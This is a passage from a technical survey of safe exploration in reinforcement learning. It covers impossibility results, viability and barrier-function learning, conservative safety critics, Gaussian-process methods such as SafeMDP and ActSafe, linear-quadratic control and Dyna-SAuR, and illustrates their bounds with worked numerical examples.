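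The safety estimate is only partly responsible for MoViL's results. MoViL's nominal policy imitates the highest-reward trajectories among those whose cost was at most 10. On the first eight tasks, this policy alone earned more reward than the full method and had an average cost close to the limit, which the safety check then reduced.

When an action fails the check, MoViL considers that action and nine variations, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost without checking whether it would pass. The prediction is for an agent that afterwards behaves like the agents in the recorded data, so MoViL can choose an action that suits their behaviour over one that a more careful policy could use safely.

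## What can be guaranteed without a model

MoViL's training caused no violations only because it learned from a record of violations that other agents had already caused. A learner without such a record has to discover for itself which actions are fatal. Careful sampling can reduce the number of failures, but no algorithm can guarantee zero failures without assumptions about the dynamics.

### Two ships with the same record

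Two hypothetical ships behave identically at heights 1 and 2. At height 3, high thrust makes the first ship hover and low thrust makes a crash unavoidable. The second ship's engine stalls at high thrust near the ground, so these outcomes are reversed. Switching the engine off at height 3 crashes both ships.

A learner has flown one of these ships for a long time at heights 1 and 2, and now reaches height 3 for the first time. Both ships would have produced the same record, so the learner's choice can't depend on which one it is flying. If it picks high thrust with probability p, the second ship is doomed with probability at least p, and the first with probability 1 − p. One of these numbers is at least 50%, so no rule, random or not, can guarantee a failure probability below 50% on both ships. If only one of 100 thrust settings is safe, the same argument raises this bound to 99%.

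More flights at heights 1 and 2 wouldn't help, because nothing connects them with height 3. The learner can't just avoid height 3 either, since it doesn't know beforehand which actions lead there, and an untried action at height 1 might also be fatal. If an engineer told it that low thrust at height 1 was safe, it could hover there forever without failing, but it would never learn about the other actions.

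Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe an extreme case from earlier work, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action brings unlimited benefit, the other brings unlimited harm, and the agent can only guess which is which. They prove a similar result for an agent that can also abstain. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

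Suppose L is 1, and every input in 1,000 rounds lies 1,000 units from the familiar one. In a good world, committing always earns 1. In a bad world, the reward falls with distance, and committing earns −999. The agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining. If it ever commits, it loses at least 999 in the bad world, and if it never commits, it forgoes 1,000 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected loss is therefore at least 499.5 whatever the agent does. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, such a loss grows at least in proportion to that number too.

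In their positive result, the algorithm has a safe way out, and its average loss per round, compared with always choosing correctly, falls toward zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, where the limit on how fast rewards change also limits the loss from a mistake, and it stops committing where the evidence already shows harm. The bound on its loss grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most useful when there are few.

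A ship at height 3 doesn't meet these conditions. No action is known to be safe there, and the action chosen determines where the ship goes next, whereas in Liaw and Plaut's model the next input doesn't depend on the action. Their algorithm also allows mistakes of limited size, which makes sense when the loss is money but less so when it is a crash.

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) require every action to satisfy a safety constraint that the learner doesn't know. They state that this is impossible unless the learner starts with some actions known to be safe. Their algorithm keeps the candidate constraints that fit the feedback so far, and permits an action only if it is safe under all of them. All of its actions are then safe with probability at least 1 − 3δ, where δ is a small number the user chooses.

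With the two ships as candidates, neither high nor low thrust at height 3 would qualify. If the engineer allowed every conceivable constraint as a candidate, the permitted set would never grow beyond the initial safe actions, because feedback on those actions gives no information about the others. The algorithm's ability to learn safely therefore depends on the list of candidates, which is prior knowledge. Sridharan and Yoo also define a measure of how strongly the need to stay safe conflicts with the need to learn, and prove that if it stays large, no safe algorithm can approach the performance of the best safe action.

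### Why unsafe pairs reach zero

Without such knowledge, no method can guarantee that it will avoid every failure. Heim and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that, in a finite deterministic system, endless random sampling eventually brings the estimate for every state-action pair outside the viable set to its correct value of 0.

The proof starts from the fact that no path from an unviable state can visit the same state twice. If one could, the system could repeat the same actions forever without failing, so the starting state would be viable. With n unviable states, every path from one of them therefore ends in failure within n steps.

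This makes it possible to sort the unviable states by the longest time the system can survive from each:

1. In a state with a longest survival time of one step, every action fails at once. After the learner has tried each action there, all of the state's entries are 0, and so is its estimated measure.
2. In a state with a longest survival time of two steps, every action leads either to failure or to a state from step 1. The next time the learner tries each action, its entry becomes 0.
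3. The same argument applies to survival times of three steps, four steps and so on, until every unviable state has a measure of 0.
4. The remaining unsafe pairs start in viable states and lead to failure or to an unviable state. Each becomes 0 the next time the learner tries it.

Unlimited random sampling ensures that the learner tries every state-action pair again after its estimates for the states that pair leads to have become correct. This can take many trials. Suppose a system has 100 states and four actions, which makes 400 pairs, and ten unviable states form a row in which every action leads to the next state and the last state leads to a crash. The estimate for each state becomes correct only after the estimate for the next state is correct and the learner has then sampled all four actions. Sampling four particular pairs out of 400 takes an average of 400 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4),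 or about 833 trials, so the whole row takes about 8,300. About 83 of those trials end in a crash, although four crashes, one for each action in the last state, would have been enough.

The theorem alone doesn't ensure that the table is useful. A table that starts with 0 in every entry satisfies the theorem from the beginning but permits nothing. The rest of the guarantee comes from the optimistic start.

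### Exclusions are reliable before approvals are

When the table starts optimistically, no entry can fall below its true score. This follows from Heim and colleagues' update rule, though they don't state it as a theorem.

Suppose every entry is at least as high as its true score when the learner tries a pair. Only that pair's entry changes. If the system fails, the new entry is 0, which is correct. Otherwise, the new entry is the number of positive entries at the next state. Every viable action there has a true score of at least 1, so its entry must be positive. The count includes all the viable actions, and perhaps some unviable ones, so the new entry is also at least as high as its true score. The table starts with this property, and every update preserves it.

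An entry of 0 is therefore always right, so the learner can rule out that action even after a single crash, whatever order it has tried things in. A positive entry can be wrong. In the earlier trace, low thrust at height 3 kept a positive score through three trials, although it was fatal all along. The optimistic tables for the two ships would both give high and low thrust a 3 at height 3, and in each table one of those 3s would be badly wrong.

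A filter that blocks only actions with a score of 0 therefore never blocks a viable action, but at first it hardly protects the ship. Engineers usually want an unfinished safety system to err the other way, by allowing too little rather than too much.

Together, the two results give full convergence. Once every unsafe pair has a score of 0, the count of positive entries at each state is correct. Each viable pair then gets its exact score the next time the learner tries it.

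In a deterministic system, the learner can confirm that it has finished. It tries every pair that still has a positive entry and checks whether any entry changes. If none does, every positive pair leads to a state that has not failed and that also has a positive pair. The positive pairs then form a control constraint, so the system can stay among them forever and all of them are viable. For the four-height ship, this check takes seven trials, and a successful check involves no crashes.

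The same reasoning can certify part of a table early. If the ship has used low thrust at height 1 and stayed at height 1, repeating that action is safe forever. The learner must record where each action led, which amounts to a small model of the transitions it has seen. The certificate covers only actions the learner has already tried, so it doesn't conflict with the argument about the two ships.

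No such check works when transitions are random. If hovering fails once in 1,000 firings on average, there is about a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 firings.

### What smoothing gives up

When the safety measure is stored in a table, any excluded state-action pair is certain to be unviable, because a crash changes only one entry. With a Gaussian process, a crash also lowers the scores of neighbouring pairs, so some viable pairs may be excluded.

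Suppose the Gaussian process gives two nearby state-action pairs a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. The ship tries one and crashes. The mean for the other falls to 0.025 and its standard deviation to about 0.06, so its estimated probability of being viable is 66%. If the optimistic set requires 70%, the learner excludes this pair without trying it. The exclusion is wrong if the pair is viable, and pairs leading to that state may then get targets that are too low.

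Outdated targets can also cause the opposite error by keeping a fatal pair in the optimistic set, so neither exclusions nor approvals are certain. Heim and colleagues accept this loss of certainty and report that in practice their estimates approached conservative subsets of the viable set. Users often want a conservative estimate, but this result comes from two simulated systems and is not guaranteed.

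### A finite number of unsafe choices

Random systems need a different method for reaching certainty. The barrier function of Castellano and colleagues keeps the one-sided property in these systems because a state-action pair's score falls to minus infinity only after an event proves that the pair carries a risk of damage that no later choice could remove.

The idea grew out of two earlier papers by Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, both from 2020. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* contrasted the slot-machine problem, in which the expected number of unsafe pulls is finite, with the search for the most profitable machine, in which the expected number of bad pulls grows without limit. *Assured RL* introduced an early form of the barrier function and its update for systems with states.

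The 2021 algorithm repeats three steps. It draws a pair at random from those it has not excluded, samples one transition from that pair, and applies the barrier update. If T is the number of samples until it has excluded every unsafe pair, Castellano and colleagues prove that

average of T ≤ (L + 1) × (N / ρ) × ln(N + 1).

N is the number of state-action pairs, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any outcome, including damage. L is the lag, the largest number of steps the learner may have to wait before an unsafe choice can result in damage.

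The factor L + 1 appears because the proof works backwards from the damage in stages, as it does for the deterministic table. Each stage resembles the slot-machine problem, with at most N machines and a chance of at least ρ that pulling an unsafe one reveals it. The logarithm appears because random draws take a long time to hit the last few pairs.

For 100 states, four actions, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a lag of 10, the bound on the average number of samples is 11 × 4,000 × ln 401, or about 264,000. The learner has at least a 99% chance of finishing within about 1.5 million samples.

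Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, and an example shows by how much. Suppose again that ten unsafe states form a row. Each action there has a 10% chance of moving the system one state closer to damage, or of causing damage in the last state, and otherwise takes it to a safe state. The other 90 states are safe whatever the system does. The averages for this example are exact calculations:

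| Quantity | Upper bound | Average in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Samples until every unsafe pair is excluded | 264,000 | 79,150 |
| Unsafe choices (exposure) | 264,000 | 4,150 |
| Damaging events | 400 | 4 |

The bound on exposure is the same as the bound on samples because the proof assumes that any sample could be unsafe, though only about one in twenty was in the example. There can be at most 400 damaging events, because each one permanently excludes the pair that caused it and there are only 400 pairs. If every damaging event means a repair, the bound on damaging events matters most.

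Finding out what is safe also takes far fewer samples than finding the best policy. One damaging event is enough to rule out a pair, whereas comparing two good policies requires accurate averages. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples per pair needed to learn the barrier is proportional to (L + 1)/ρ, which is 110 in the example. Castellano and colleagues cite a corresponding factor of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) for finding a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best. This factor is a million when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

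### The conditions behind the bound

A model-free learner can't detect when it has finished. A user who knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, and that the lag is at most 10, can stop after 1.5 million samples and be 99% confident that the remaining pairs are safe. But these two bounds are facts about the dynamics, which the learner doesn't have. If the smallest probability were one in a million, the remaining pairs would almost certainly still include some unsafe ones by then.

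The algorithm must also be able to sample any pair at will, including pairs in states that may lead to damage, which is hard to arrange on a physical machine. A ship on one long flight could reach height 3 and never be able to test height 2 again. The algorithm would still exclude only unsafe pairs, but the bound on how long it takes to find them all would no longer apply.

Castellano and colleagues used longer episodes in their experiment, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. A simulated robot moved at constant speed in a square room with an obstacle in the middle and controlled only its direction. The researchers divided its position, heading and steering into 28,224 state-action pairs. They learned the barrier over two million episodes, each starting in a random state and ending after a collision or 100 steps.

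A standard learner then used the barrier while learning to reach a corner of the room. With the barrier, the robot reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs. Without it, the robot succeeded in 49 of 100 runs, whether it had trained for 20,000 episodes or 50,000. The barrier therefore made the task much easier to learn, but the comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the barrier. The robot with the barrier also stayed farther from the obstacle, probably in part because of the strict definition of safety, under which a single collision from anywhere in a grid cell rules out that action for the whole cell.

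### When some damage is acceptable

Permanently excluding an action after one damaging event makes sense only if the user accepts no risk. In the slot-machine setting, Castellano and colleagues also consider a user who accepts any machine with a damage probability of at most μ. One damaging pull does not establish that a machine exceeds this limit, so the learner needs a statistical test.

After each pull, the learner compares how likely that machine's results are under two damage probabilities, μ and a slightly lower value, μ − ε. It discards the machine once the results are at least 1/α times as likely under μ as under μ − ε. The learner eventually discards an unsafe machine with probability one. The probability that it wrongly discards a machine with a damage probability of μ − ε or less is at most α. Neither guarantee applies to machines in between.

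With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the learner discards each unsafe machine after at most 146 pulls on average. Under the strict rule, a machine that causes damage on a tenth of its pulls lasts only ten pulls on average. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the limit to about 730 pulls, so a finer distinction between acceptable and unacceptable machines requires many more unsafe pulls. Exposure stays finite, but the learner will also discard some machines that meet the user's standard, so an exclusion is no longer certain to be correct.

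### Teaching a network to overestimate risk

These results depend on a separate entry for each state-action pair, which a neural network doesn't have. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to limit failures throughout a network's training by making it overestimate risk. Their safety critic estimates the probability of failure for each pair, using only a signal that indicates when a failure has occurred. They acknowledge that an agent with only this signal has to fail a few times.

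In each round of training, the critic Q minimises

α × [average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

The squared term fits the usual recursion. The bracketed term pushes risk scores up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the record, with a strength set by the weight α.

For a table with one entry per state-action pair, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact effect of one round. The new score equals its target plus α × (the action's share of the policy's choices / the action's share of the record − 1). The table below shows three actions in one state with α = 0.05, one of the values the researchers tried.

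| Action | Share of the policy's choices | Share of the record | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | +0.10 |
| B | 20% | 40% | −0.025 |
| C | 20% | 40% | −0.025 |

The critic overestimates risk by 0.05 on average over the policy's choices, but it underestimates the risk of B and C, so it is "conservative" only on average. The differences between actions also help explain why the method can work. The critic overestimates risk most for action A, which the policy tends to choose despite little evidence.

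Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and checks whether any has a risk score below a threshold. Either way, it takes the action with the lowest score, which favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The threshold is (1 − γ) × (χ − the recent failure rate), where χ is the highest failure probability per episode that the user accepts. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass. Early in training, when failures are common, the agent therefore relies on picking the lowest score.

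### A bound above one

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy may change in each update. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the action probabilities of the old and new policies, and keep its average below a step limit d. They then prove that after each update, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d) × γ × m/(1 − γ)².

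Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and m is the largest change in the risk of failure, over all states, from using the new policy for one step.

The last term allows for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, it equals √0.02 × 0.99/0.0001 × m, or about 1,400 times m. If the update changes the risk by a tenth of a percentage point in even one state, this term is 1.4. Since a probability is never above 1, the bound then rules out nothing unless the term for the overestimate offsets this one.

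Offsetting it requires Δ to be at least 14 times m. Nobody can calculate m before the update, so the proof uses its largest possible value, 2. The critic would then have to overestimate risk by more than 28, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap its scores at 1, so the guarantee can't be established in advance at these settings. Smaller updates would help, but with m = 2 and no overestimate, bringing the last term down to 0.01 would take a step limit of about 10⁻¹³. The researchers also note that if the critic overestimates risk too much, the agent finds no action that passes the threshold.

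They also prove a limit on the total number of failures during training. If the accepted failure probability χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the policy updates, the total over T transitions grows no faster than √T. The failure rate then falls toward zero, but the total can still grow without limit. For example, a limit of 100 failures in the first 10,000 transitions would become 1,000 in the first million. By contrast, the barrier learner's expected number of unsafe choices never exceeds a fixed number. The proof of the √T result also assumes that the overestimate offsets the last term of the earlier bound, so it has the same difficulty.

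### Failures with a limit of zero

The experiments are better evidence of how the method performs than the bound, which is weak but doesn't show that the method is unsafe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand.

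They compared the conservative critic with a standard algorithm without a safety constraint, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for failure, an established constrained method, and a safety critic that used 20 networks to estimate uncertainty. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or higher task rewards. Two of the other methods also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training. Each result combines four random seeds.

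The researchers then varied the limit on failure probability. Lower limits led to fewer failures and slower progress on the task, as they had predicted. But quite a few failures still occurred when they set the limit to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory doesn't account for. Failure rates fell quickly after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. By then, a walking robot could have fallen many times even though its user had asked for no falls.

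## What assumptions about the dynamics add

Failure signals alone can't guarantee zero falls, because they carry no information about untried actions. An assumption about the dynamics or the safety signal provides this information by linking untried actions to tried ones. Stronger assumptions let the learner infer more from each sample, but they are more likely to be false.

### A safety signal that changes gradually

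Suppose a rover can measure a safety margin wherever it stands, such as how much steeper the ground could get before the rover tipped over. If the margin changes by at most L per metre, a margin of q at one position guarantees that every position within q/L metres is safe. The rover can drive to the edge of that area, measure again, and extend it.

SafeMDP, an algorithm that Turchetta and coauthors published in 2016, works this way. Turchetta and colleagues describe its premises in their later work on goal-directed rovers. Like those rovers, the agent knows where each move leads. It starts from a small set of states known to be safe and adds a state x to the safe set if some state z already in the set satisfies

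l(z) − L × d(x, z) ≥ 0,

where l(z) is a cautious estimate of the margin at z and d is the distance between the two states.

Consider a row of positions one metre apart, where the rover's measurements are exact:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The rover starts at position 0 with a slope limit of 0.5 per metre. Its margin of 1.2 covers 2.4 metres, so positions 1 and 2 are safe. At position 2, a margin of 1.3 covers 2.6 metres and adds positions 3 and 4. At position 4, a margin of 0.6 adds position 5. The margin of 0.3 at position 5 covers only 0.6 metres, so the rover has to stop. It has found six of the seven safe positions without a failure. Position 6 is also safe, but the slope limit only guarantees that its margin is at least −0.2.

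A state with a good margin can still be unsafe if the only way out leads somewhere dangerous. SafeMDP therefore also excludes states that the agent can't reach safely or can't safely return from. This deals with unviable states, but only because the agent knows where each move leads.

SafeMDP can be slow to use what it has learned. If the margin at each position in a row of m positions is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify the whole row, while the method of Turchetta and colleagues needs only one.

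Real measurements are noisy, so these methods fit a Gaussian process to the safety signal and use the lower end of its confidence range as l(z). The Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two points are related. The confidence ranges are reliable only if the signal's norm under this kernel is at most some bound B. The norm is larger for signals that vary more sharply than the kernel implies. With B = 2 and a common kernel with a length scale of one metre, the signal can differ by at most 0.2 between positions 10 centimetres apart and by at most 1.8 between positions a metre apart. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, their method takes only safe actions with high probability.

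The assumption doesn't help a learner that observes only failures. The learner's signal is +1 at every safe position and −1 at the first unsafe one, so it can drop by 2 within a metre. With L = 2, a margin of 1 guarantees safety for only half a metre, so the rover never leaves position 0. A cliff edge causes a similar problem if the sensor measures only the slope under the wheels, because the ground can be level right up to the drop.

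### A model that is wrong by a limited amount

SafeMDP requires an exact model of where each move leads. Engineers often have only an approximate model, but they may be able to bound its error.

Suppose the engineer's table for the four-height spaceship is correct, but the engineer can guarantee only that each entry is within one height of the true value. The trimming procedure still works if it keeps a state-action pair only when every possible next height still has a pair left. Three pairs remain: low and high thrust at height 1, and high thrust at height 2. The ship can fly between those two heights forever, but it can't use the other four viable pairs.

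Flying the three permitted pairs shows that the table is exact for them. This doesn't help with the other pairs unless their errors are connected. Suppose the engineer also knows that a thrust setting has the same error at neighbouring heights. Low thrust was exact at height 1, so it must also be exact at height 2. High thrust was exact at height 2, so it must let the ship hover at height 3. Every height the ship could reach by switching the engine off at height 1 now has a permitted action, so the ship can try it. The result also shows what happens with the engine off at height 2. The ship learns all seven viable pairs without crashing.

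Applying the same reasoning to the ship whose engine stalls at high thrust near the ground would destroy the ship. Its table would be exact at height 2 but wrong at height 3, a combination the engineer had ruled out.

In 2019, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues published an early system of this kind, a general safety framework for robots with uncertain dynamics. It used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and treated the model's error as a worst-case disturbance. Eisele and colleagues place it among methods that achieve safety during training by making strong assumptions, such as known or stable dynamics and an existing safe controller.

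### Expanding a set of safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, applied this approach to systems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm, ActSafe, certifies whole policies instead of single states. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most d, where the cost might be 1 for each collision. A single episode can still exceed the limit. The main premises are:

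- The next state is an unknown function of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The function has a slope limit L_f and a norm of at most B relative to a chosen kernel.
- The cost is a known function with a slope limit L_c.
- The user can supply at least one policy that already meets the cost limit.

A Gaussian process fitted to the recorded transitions gives a range of plausible models. For each policy π′ already in the safe set, the algorithm finds the highest expected cost under any of these models, P(π′). It then adds a new policy π if

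P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D is an upper limit on how much the cost can rise when π replaces π′. If the two policies' actions differ by a small amount Δ at every step of an episode of T steps, then

D = T × (L_c Δ + T C_max L_f Δ / σ),

where C_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

This limit permits only tiny changes. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, both slope limits and the maximum cost are 1, σ is 0.1, and the known policy is 5 units below the cost limit. The new policy's actions may then differ from the known policy's by at most 0.00005. If actions range from −1 to 1, moving from one end to the other would take 40,000 such changes, even if the 5 units of room never shrank. Repeated measurement can lower P(π′) and create more room, so in its first phase ActSafe runs the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain states. After a set number of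 episodes, it switches to maximizing reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm runs meets the cost limit, including the first. They also prove that the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one in the region that safe expansion can reach after a finite number of episodes. That number grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies it by at least 64.

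The researchers acknowledge that the proven algorithm is hard to run on continuous systems. Their practical version searches for a policy that meets the cost limit under all currently plausible models, instead of keeping a list of safe policies. They tested it with Gaussian processes on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with ten episodes of exploration. ActSafe incurred no safety costs, whereas a version that relied on the average model did. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward because it was more cautious.

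For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. Untrained networks can't support any claim about safety, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without having to be safe. After that, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than the methods they compared it with. In one navigation task with sparse rewards, it still exceeded the limit once.

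Taking 200,000 steps is realistic for a robot that can practise in a padded room. Because the experiment uses that many steps, it tests a different claim from the theorem, which covers the first episode.

### Testing each policy on sampled models

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard. Vignola and colleagues argue that earlier methods approximate this search with heuristics, so their proven guarantees no longer hold. Their alternative, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, draws M random models from a Gaussian process before training and permits a policy only if it meets a tightened cost limit on all M.

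They assume that an engineer supplies an approximate model and a number B that bounds its error, and that at least one policy is safe, with some room to spare, for every system within that error. The approximate model can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The proof then has three steps:

1. If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere.
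2. A policy's expected cost on that model differs from its true cost by at most ζ × √n × T² × C_max / σ, where n is the number of state variables.
3. The algorithm subtracts this amount from the cost limit. A policy that meets the reduced limit on every sampled model meets it on the accurate one, and therefore meets the original limit on the real system.

The algorithm doesn't need to identify which sample is accurate. As new transitions arrive, it moves any sampled prediction outside the Gaussian process's confidence range to the edge of that range, which can only bring the accurate sample closer to the truth.

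The required number of samples rises steeply with B. Even without the term for ζ, which would only raise the number, a system with four state variables needs about 8,900 samples for 95% confidence when B is 2, and about 200 million when B is 3. The accuracy requirement is also severe. With the same 100-step episodes and noise as before, and 5 units of room in the cost limit, one sample would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.000025 everywhere.

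Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be large, but report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, and they used 30. On the pendulum and the cart, their method stayed within the cost limit in every training episode across five random seeds, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it. On the cart, the method also needed earlier data to start safely.

These results support testing a policy on several models, but they don't test the theorem. For speed, the main experiments drew a fresh prediction at every step instead of following one sampled model through an episode, and the proof doesn't cover this shortcut. They also used a fixed penalty to discourage violations, so the planner could in principle have accepted one. In a separate comparison on the cart, a variant that drew new models after each episode had small violations.

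This algorithm explores differently from ActSafe. Each policy maximizes reward, subject to the requirement that it is expected to encounter at least a certain amount of uncertainty. The algorithm stops when no safe policy can meet this requirement. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one that gradual, safe changes can reach. A better safe policy may exist that such changes cannot reach, and the algorithm will never find it.

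They also tried the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The car's state included recent measurements and commands, which made 45 inputs, too many for their Gaussian processes. They used five neural networks instead, and they state that the theorems do not carry over to this version. They first recorded 25,000 real transitions with a safe but slow policy. In each of three runs, the car then trained for 75 episodes, improved on that policy, and kept the energy lost in collisions within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres.

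### When the equations are linear

The strongest assumption here concerns the form of the dynamics. If a system is linear, experience in one place applies everywhere. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied the simplest case, in which one control u moves one position x:

x′ = a x + b u + w.

The learner doesn't know a or b, and it has to keep the position in a safe range while using little control. The noise w is normally distributed and can push the system out of any fixed range, so the constraint applies to the expected next position, a x + b u, which must stay within limits.

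Even with only two unknown numbers, a and b, the first trial already has to be safe. Schiffer and Janson point out that if a and b could be anything, no first action is certain to satisfy the limits. They therefore assume that the learner starts with a range for each number and a controller that keeps the system safe during an initial period.

To see how narrow the ranges must be, suppose a drone is at position 1, its expected next position must lie between −1 and 1, and the drone can push back towards zero with a force v, so u = −v.

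| Range of a | Range of b | Push needed in the worst case | Largest push that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.92 |

In the first row, a drone with strong drift and weak motors needs a push of at least 2, but the same push would throw a drone with weak drift and strong motors past −1. No push is safe for both, so the drone is in the same position as the two ships. In the second row, any push between 0.88 and 1.92 works. With limits of ±1, a safe push exists whenever the distance from zero is at most

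(b_max + b_min) / (a_max b_max − a_min b_min).

This is 0.8 for the wide ranges and 2 for the narrow ones. So even if it learns nothing, the drone with narrow ranges can stay within the limits forever if the noise never moves it by more than 1.

A controller that learns might work with wider ranges, because each step narrows them. Schiffer and Janson write that, to their knowledge, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information is necessary. Kushwaha and Biron list the related open question of whether any control satisfies both a stability condition and a safety condition when the model is uncertain.

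Once the learner has a safe start, the linear form makes it possible to bound how much performance it loses by staying safe. Schiffer and Janson's algorithm first adds random variation to the initial controller, then repeatedly re-estimates a and b and adopts the best controller that is safe for all values still plausible. The probability that it ever breaks the limits shrinks faster than 1/T, where T is the number of steps. The total performance it loses, compared with the best controller in a given class, grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

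If the noise is large enough to push the system from one limit to the other fairly often, the extra cost grows only with √T, or 1,000 times a constant over a million steps. The safety requirement helps the learner estimate the dynamics. If a controller always pushes in proportion to the position, u = −Kx, the data follow x′ = (a − bK)x + w, and the learner can estimate only the combination a − bK. A safe controller has to depart from this proportion near a limit, which lets the learner separate a from b. Schiffer and Janson therefore describe the exploration as free.

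The proofs cover one position and one control, although the researchers expect the main conclusions to hold more generally. A larger worry is that the system might not be linear. Assuming linearity lets a drone learn a and b quickly, but a drone that learned them near the middle of a room would also apply them near the walls, where the air flow is different, without checking that they still hold.

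### Where the constants come from

All these guarantees depend on numbers the user must supply: a slope limit, a norm bound, or ranges for a and b. The most serious objection to this line of work is that users rarely know these numbers. If they guess them or choose whatever seems to work, nobody has shown that the theorem applies to the real system.

The rover shows what a wrong guess does. Its true margins never change by more than 0.4 per metre between neighbouring positions.

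| Slope limit used | Positions the rover certifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 7 | Position 7 is unsafe |
| 0.5 | 0 to 5 | Safe, misses one position |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | Safe, misses three positions |

Setting the limit too high keeps the rover out of some territory, while setting it too low can destroy the rover. An engineer who is unsure can therefore choose a high value, but no higher than 1.2, because above that the rover could never leave its starting position.

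Data from the rover's own drive can show that a limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. The margins at positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.3, so the rover can reject a limit of 0.25 before it drives to position 7. But no number of measurements behind the rover can show that the ground ahead isn't steeper. The rover could double the steepest change it has measured so far, 0.4, and use a limit of 0.8, with which it would safely reach position 4. It would then be assuming instead that the ground ahead is at most twice as steep as the ground behind. This may be easier to defend than a number chosen in advance, but it still concerns places the rover hasn't visited.

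The norm bound B is harder to judge than a slope. An engineer may know from the size of a motor how fast a robot can accelerate, but data sheets don't list the norm of a function, which also depends on the choice of kernel. The theory of Vignola and colleagues requires an exploration threshold that they found difficult to estimate, so they tuned it. They argue that this affects performance and not safety, at least in theory. That argument doesn't cover the number of sampled models or the amount by which the algorithm tightens the cost limit. They fixed the number of models to match ActSafe's amount of computation, and found by experiment that they could tighten the limit less than ActSafe does.

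The theorems are still useful. They identify what has to be true for a system to be safe from the first step, and an engineer can argue about whether it is. They also led to the design rule of planning for all plausible models instead of the average one, and following it reduced violations in every comparison these two groups ran. But when someone has tuned the constants until the failures stopped, the evidence for safety is the tuning experiment rather than the theorem.

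### Avoiding what the model does not know

Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, does not need the constants. It trains an ensemble of seven neural networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. It treats the model as reliable where disagreement is below a threshold. When it trains its safety filter on simulated steps, it counts entering an uncertain region as a failure, just like a crash. The real system then runs with this filter, and the new data reduce the disagreement, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

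The filter earns 1 for every simulated step in which the system is both safe and within the trusted region, and loses 1/(1 − γ) when it leaves. From the resulting value Q, Eisele and colleagues derive a lower limit on the average time until the system leaves:

average time ≥ log_γ[(1 − (1 − γ)Q) / 2].

If the filter's true value in the model is 50 and γ = 0.99, the system stays inside for at least 138 steps on average. But the method only estimates this value with a network, and the real system may behave differently from the model.

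Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole close to the end of its track, and Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with, including one that limits failures only on average and one that learns a filter without a model of its own.

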